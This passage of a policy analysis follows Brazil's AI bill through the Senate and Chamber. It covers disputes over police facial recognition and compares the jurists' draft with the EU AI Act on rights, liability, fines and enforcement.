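Probably the best argument for regulated use is that alerts tied to warrants could lead to fewer arbitrary stops than ordinary policing. Officers who stop people on a hunch also make mistakes, and their hunches may be racist. But the warrants would have to be up to date, and the campaign's objection to scanning everyone else would still apply.

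### From the jurists' draft to the Senate's text

Gomes's rewrite of April 2024 prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain the proof, except for minor offences;
- searches for victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to life;
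- crimes in progress with a maximum sentence of more than two years;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

The last exception covers the main purpose of systems like Rio's, so the new prohibition would have left much of the existing practice in place. Gomes had also removed the requirement for a specific federal law.

In a joint reply with the campaign and criminal-justice groups on 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) asked him to delete all four exceptions, because each would still let the police scan everyone in the area. The signatories cited a mother and son whom police approached violently in Bahia, and a football supporter whom officers led out of a full stadium in Sergipe, where the authorities then stopped using the system. They also complained that the rewrite had removed the minimum guarantees in the jurists' text. The coalition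 had called the jurists' article 15 unconstitutional nine months earlier, but that article was now the better of the two available texts.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede nevertheless supported the Senate's bill. Its *Open Letter* of July 2024 called Bill 2338/2023 a good guide for regulation, and a 2024 leaflet from the coalition urged Congress to advance the version of 4 July. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the Senate's final text kept the ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for specific situations. Paula Guedes, of the coalition's working group on AI, told the outlet that the bill's approval was urgent.

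The coalition had compromised but not changed its mind. The bill still contained rights and duties that the coalition had wanted since 2022, and defeating it would not have stopped the police from using facial recognition.

### The Chamber of Deputies

The coalition continued to lobby the Chamber. In August 2025 it addressed a paper on the bill's risk categories, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), to the special committee on AI. The committee also received *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders (DPU). They counted 337 active facial recognition projects in public security, which could affect 81 million people. CESeC had previously counted at least 195.

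Nunes hoped that CESeC's findings would guide the Chamber's work on the bill, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). The researchers recommended that investigators get a judge's authorisation before using information from facial recognition. They also wanted limits on how long biometric data could be stored and stricter control of the private companies that run the systems. These recommendations would regulate police facial recognition, which CESeC had asked the jurists in 2022 to prohibit.

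INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties organisations, took a similar approach in *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025). The report aims to combat the spread of facial recognition in public security and sets out principles to reduce the harm to human rights. The preface to the Portuguese edition warns that Brazilian forces are rapidly acquiring the technology without any regulation.

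## Academics: does the European approach suit Brazil?

Most academic arguments about the jurists' draft start from its resemblance to the European Union's AI Act. Critics often treated the draft as a *legal transplant*, a rule or model taken from another country's law. They also saw it as an example of the *Brussels effect*, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders through markets or imitation. But the resemblance alone does not show how strict the draft is or whether it suits Brazil's regulators and companies.

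### What the jurists took from Europe

When the jurists finished in December 2022, the EU had not yet adopted its act, and their main European model was the European Commission's original proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Both texts begin their prohibitions with subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities, in that order. Article 20 of the jurists' draft and article 14 of the proposal also list, in the same order, the same five things that human supervisors must be able to do, such as notice their own tendency to trust the machine too much.

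The closest match is the high-risk item on police software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns in crimes. The jurists' text is almost a word-for-word translation of an item on the Commission's list, which the EU dropped from its final act.

The Commission's proposal has no counterpart to other parts of the draft, including the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, the liability rules, and the duty of public bodies to hold hearings before using a high-risk system. The definitions of direct and indirect discrimination come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, as Pacheco pointed out in his justification for the bill.

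ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações*, an article-by-article comparison, found Brazilian parallels for only 14 of the 39 obligations in the EU's act, so the Brazilian text it examined was far from a copy. The institute seems to have used one of the Senate's rewrites, though, and the share could be different for the jurists' draft.

### Was the draft stricter than the European rules?

| Subject | Jurists' draft (2022) | Commission's proposal (2021) | Final EU act (2024) |
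|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Three, plus conditions on police biometrics | Three, plus real-time police biometrics with exceptions | Eight, including emotion recognition at work |
| High-risk uses | 14 listed uses | Eight areas, plus AI in products under safety laws | Same structure, but suppliers can show that a listed use is safe |
| Other systems | Risk assessment, data and security measures, explanations | Mainly disclosure, for example by chatbots | Mainly disclosure |
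| Rights of affected people | Information, explanation, contestation, human review | Almost none beyond disclosure | Complaint, and explanation of significant high-risk decisions |
| Liability | Strict or with presumed fault | Not covered | Not covered |
| Crimes that justify live face recognition | Maximum sentence above two years | Listed crimes, maximum of at least three years | Listed crimes, maximum of at least four years |
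| Highest fine | R$50 million per infraction, at most 2% of Brazilian turnover | €30 million or 6% of world turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |

The industry coalition of November 2023 was wrong about the fines when it said that the draft's liability and penalty rules would make Brazil one of the strictest countries in the world. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million under the final EU act, but only about €9 million per infraction under the draft, at the exchange rate of late 2022. For a start-up with a turnover of €1 million, the limits would be €70,000 under the EU act and €20,000 under the draft. The draft's one harsh penalty was in article 36, which required the authority to fine any company that supplied or used an excessive-risk system and to suspend at least part of its activities.

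The coalition had a better case on liability. The EU's act has no liability rules. A separate 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, but the victim must normally show that the product was defective. The jurists' draft did not require a defect for high-risk systems, and it also covered companies that used them.

Rodrigo Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's national mint, warned senators at a hearing that under the draft, the supplier of a diagnostic system could be liable for each wrong prediction, even if the system made fewer mistakes than doctors (Senado Federal, *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). By contrast, he said, a drug company is not liable for a side effect it has disclosed, because regulators have already weighed the drug's risks against its benefits.

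The draft was also stricter with ordinary systems. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) notes that the Brazilian bill, unlike the EU's, regulates all AI systems in areas such as risk assessment, individual rights and governance. For example, the supplier of a music service's recommendation engine has few duties under the EU's act, but under the draft it would have had to record a risk assessment and guard against bias in the data. Neither duty is very hard to meet, but both would have applied to far more companies than the high-risk rules would have.

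The comparison is more even for high-risk systems. The EU makes suppliers complete a formal conformity assessment, which they can often carry out themselves, before they sell a system. The draft didn't require a conformity assessment, but it required every supplier and operator to complete an impact assessment. The EU's final act requires a comparable assessment of effects on fundamental rights mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, banks and insurers.

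The draft would have allowed live facial recognition for more crimes than the EU does, including ordinary theft, which then carried a maximum sentence of four years in Brazil but is not on the EU's list of crimes. However, the draft always required a judge's authorisation, whereas the EU lets the police start without one in urgent cases.

So the draft was stricter than the EU's rules on rights, liability and low-risk systems, and more lenient on fines and prohibited uses.

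ITS Rio (2024) also concluded that the Brazilian burden was heavier in some respects. It counted 57 obligations in the September 2024 version and 39 in the EU's act. By June 2025, the count in ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) had reached 68, of which 14 apply only to the public sector. These totals describe the Senate's rewrites, and a simple notice counts the same as an impact assessment. More usefully, the matrix shows that 34 of the 68 obligations fall on developers, distributors and deployers alike. A small firm that only resells a system may be unable to meet some of them.

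### The case for a Brazilian chapter on rights

In December 2023, Mendes and Kira denied that the draft was a legal transplant. Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, was defending her own work. They accepted that the draft mirrored the EU's act in many respects, including its list of high-risk uses, but argued that Brazil had taken its own approach by giving people rights they could enforce before courts and public authorities. They called this "informational due process", meaning that people affected by an automated decision should have a fair chance to understand and challenge it.

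They also argued that a biased system can worsen existing injustices in Brazil, where Black women have the lowest incomes and police violence falls disproportionately on Black people. They cited the racial disparity in facial recognition arrests as an example. This is a good reason for strong rules against discrimination, but a weaker one for relying on individual requests, because the people most at risk may not know that an algorithm has assessed them or may not have time to complain. Article 6 of the draft helps by letting organisations defend people's rights collectively in court.

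Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, gave a more technical reason, according to Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She said the EU could leave such rights out of its AI Act because its data protection law, the GDPR, already contained many of them, including human review. Brazil lacked the same set of rights and had to create them.

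If Aranha is right, comparing the two AI texts makes the draft look stricter than it was. But Brazil also has a data protection law, the LGPD. Two days earlier, Miriam Wimmer, a director of the data protection authority (ANPD) and also a member of the commission, had told the senators that the LGPD already provides for explanations and review of automated decisions. Aranha's argument is strongest on human review, because the LGPD does not require a human to carry out the review.

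Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, a competition and consumer law institute, thought no other country had created specific rights like those in the draft. She objected that they applied equally to systems at every level of risk. This is true of the right to an explanation, but the rights to contest a decision and to ask for human review depended on the decision's effects on the person. The EU later moved partly in the same direction by adding a right to an explanation to its final act.

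Mendes and Kira also gave an example where copying Europe would have left a gap. The EU kept social media recommendation systems off its high-risk list because another law, the Digital Services Act, covers them. Brazil had no equivalent law and its own bill on platforms had stalled, so the European list could be too weak for Brazil as well as too strict.

### Comparison with other countries

*Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), written for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, compares the bill with texts from the EU, Canada, Chile and international organisations. Bruno Bioni had sat on the commission that drafted the bill, so this is another defence by an insider.

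They found that many of these texts adjust a company's duties to the risk. The Canadian, Chilean and EU texts all listed examples of high-risk systems and set criteria for adding more. On this evidence, the jurists had joined an international trend instead of simply following Brussels. The evidence would be stronger if the other countries had reached the model independently. ITS Rio wrote in 2024 that Chile had taken a path similar to Europe's, so Chile's bill may also be an example of the Brussels effect.

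Bioni and colleagues considered Bill 2338/2023 the only one of the Brazilian bills that adapted the debate to local conditions. They pointed to its definitions of discrimination, its special rules for government and the role it gave vulnerable groups in assessing risks. But they wanted its impact assessments to expressly cover collective rights, such as the rights to work and to a healthy environment, and they wanted the bill to add a chapter on what the state should do to promote AI that benefits society.

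### From too little detail to too much

Pedro Ramos argued the opposite soon after the Senate set up its AI committee in August 2023, in an article that RedeGN reposted as *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. He taught at the business school Ibmec, but was also a partner in a law firm with technology clients and an adviser to the Brazilian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau.

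Ramos called the jurists' work technical and well made, and found the earlier bills too vague. But he thought the commission had gone "from 8 to 80", a Portuguese expression for jumping from one extreme to the other. His best argument is that a law aimed at the technology giants could protect them from smaller competitors. A very large company can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over millions of customers, while a small rival has to pay for much of the same work with far less income.

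The draft set a lower cap on fines for companies with lower turnover, but the cost of an impact assessment would not fall at the same rate, and the authority did not have to lighten the requirements for small firms. Later versions made more allowance for small organisations. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, noted in 2026 that the text repeatedly calls for simpler duties for small companies, start-ups and research institutions, even when their systems are high-risk.

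ITS Rio also worried about market concentration in its response to the April 2024 rewrite. It cited a European estimate that rules for high-risk AI would take 4–5% of the available investment, and feared that successful start-ups would sell to larger companies that could absorb the cost. An average of 5% seems too small to cause many such sales, although a small firm might pay a larger share.

ITS Rio wanted Brazil to follow the European model more closely on regulatory sandboxes. The EU requires its member states to set up sandboxes and gives small firms priority and free access. The rewrite, like the jurists' draft, only allowed the authorities to create them.

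Ramos also feared that companies could capture a powerful central regulator, and that prosecutors and courts would lose influence. The second fear seems misplaced, because article 6 allowed individual and collective lawsuits. He had a stronger case when he warned that a list of high-risk uses would soon be out of date. Article 18 gave the authority criteria for adding uses to the list, but none for removing uses that had turned out to be safe.

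He also wanted the Senate to consult more widely, with hearings in all five regions of Brazil and advice from countries such as India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. The commission had asked the Senate's advisers to study the laws of OECD members, which include none of these four countries. His complaint was reasonable if the aim was a law suited to a large, unequal, middle-income country.

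### The professors at the Senate

Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, told the hearing of 26 October 2023 that the jurists had regulated out of fear. She said a proper risk-based law requires identifying the risks, then collecting and analysing data, before proposing rules. She blamed the absence of scientists from the commission for some of the draft's weaknesses, including what she saw as the fiction that every AI decision can be fully traced.

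Bliacheriene was most concerned about the public sector. Brazilian courts are overloaded, and she argued that AI could sort cases, draft documents and make sure prisoners leave on the day their sentences end. She asked the senators to remove the courts from the high-risk list. The draft would have allowed these uses but added work to all of them, because the list covered the administration of justice in general. The Commission's list was narrower, covering systems that help judges interpret facts and law. Her principle that the risk lies in the activity, not in the whole field, would support copying the European wording.

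Leonardo Parentoni, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, proposed a different scale, in which the law becomes stricter the more a system replaces human decisions. He would leave a phone that recommends restaurants almost unregulated, even if the restaurants secretly pay to be recommended, but would demand high accuracy from a surgical robot. He also thought an AI system need not always outperform people. If a human expert defuses 90% of bombs and a robot only half, he would still send the robot, because a failure would destroy a machine rather than kill a person.

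The bomb example is convincing, but Parentoni's scale is too lenient when a human makes the final decision only on paper. A bank clerk may approve or refuse every loan exactly as the software recommends. His rule would treat that software leniently, although in practice it determines who gets credit.

At the same hearing, the law professor Carlos Affonso Souza spoke as a consultant to Abranet, an internet industry association with more than 400 members. He said the draft's two roles, supplier and operator, did not fit companies that build a general model for others to adapt. This was a fair criticism of a draft written before the boom in generative AI. The EU added rules for general-purpose models to its final act, and the Senate later divided the roles further.

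### Could Brazil's regulators enforce it?

The jurists' draft would have taken effect one year after publication. By then the executive would have had to choose an authority, which would have needed rules on impact assessments, sanctions and many other matters. Abraão Balbino e Silva, a senior official at the telecoms regulator Anatel, told the 24 October hearing that his agency had taken 25 years to mature and that no new body could be ready for all this work within a year.

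Wimmer was more optimistic. The ANPD had spent almost three years applying one law to nearly every sector, and she thought a central AI authority could work the same way, with a permanent forum of sector regulators and an advisory council. She presented the ANPD as a candidate but said it would need more independence and resources. Both officials had an interest in the answer, since the law could expand or reduce their agencies' powers.

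Ferreira questioned how well the draft fits with existing law. To find out whether a system discriminates against Black people, a company may need data on race, which the LGPD protects as sensitive. The Commission's proposal included an exception that let suppliers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The jurists required companies to correct bias but did not include the exception.

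A study published by the Câmara dos Deputados compared a general risk-based law with a principles-based law that leaves binding duties to each sector's regulator. It found advantages and disadvantages in both. The general model offers more legal certainty and more uniform treatment, which may encourage development.

Academic research has not settled whether such a law would help or harm the economy. Mendes (not the commission's rapporteur), Garbaccio and Francisco (2024) asked in a law journal whether AI regulation would promote or inhibit innovation in Brazil. They reviewed documents and earlier publications, which can clarify the arguments but cannot measure the effect of a law that Brazil has not yet passed.

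### Europe's second thoughts

*De Bruxelas a Brasília* (Cordeiro, April 2024) presented the views of Ivar Hartmann, a professor at the business school Insper, on how the EU's new AI Act might influence Congress. The European example has since become less clear. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, and that November it proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The technical standards were late, and many member states had not yet chosen their authorities.

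This supports Ramos, who warned in 2023 that Brazil could become a guinea pig for untested European rules. It also suggests that the jurists' one-year deadline was much too short, since the EU allowed at least two years for its high-risk rules and the Commission still proposed to delay them. But the Commission did not propose to repeal those rules, and the EU's prohibitions had already applied since February 2025. The delay is also a poor argument against the draft's rights to an explanation and human review, which did not depend on European technical standards.
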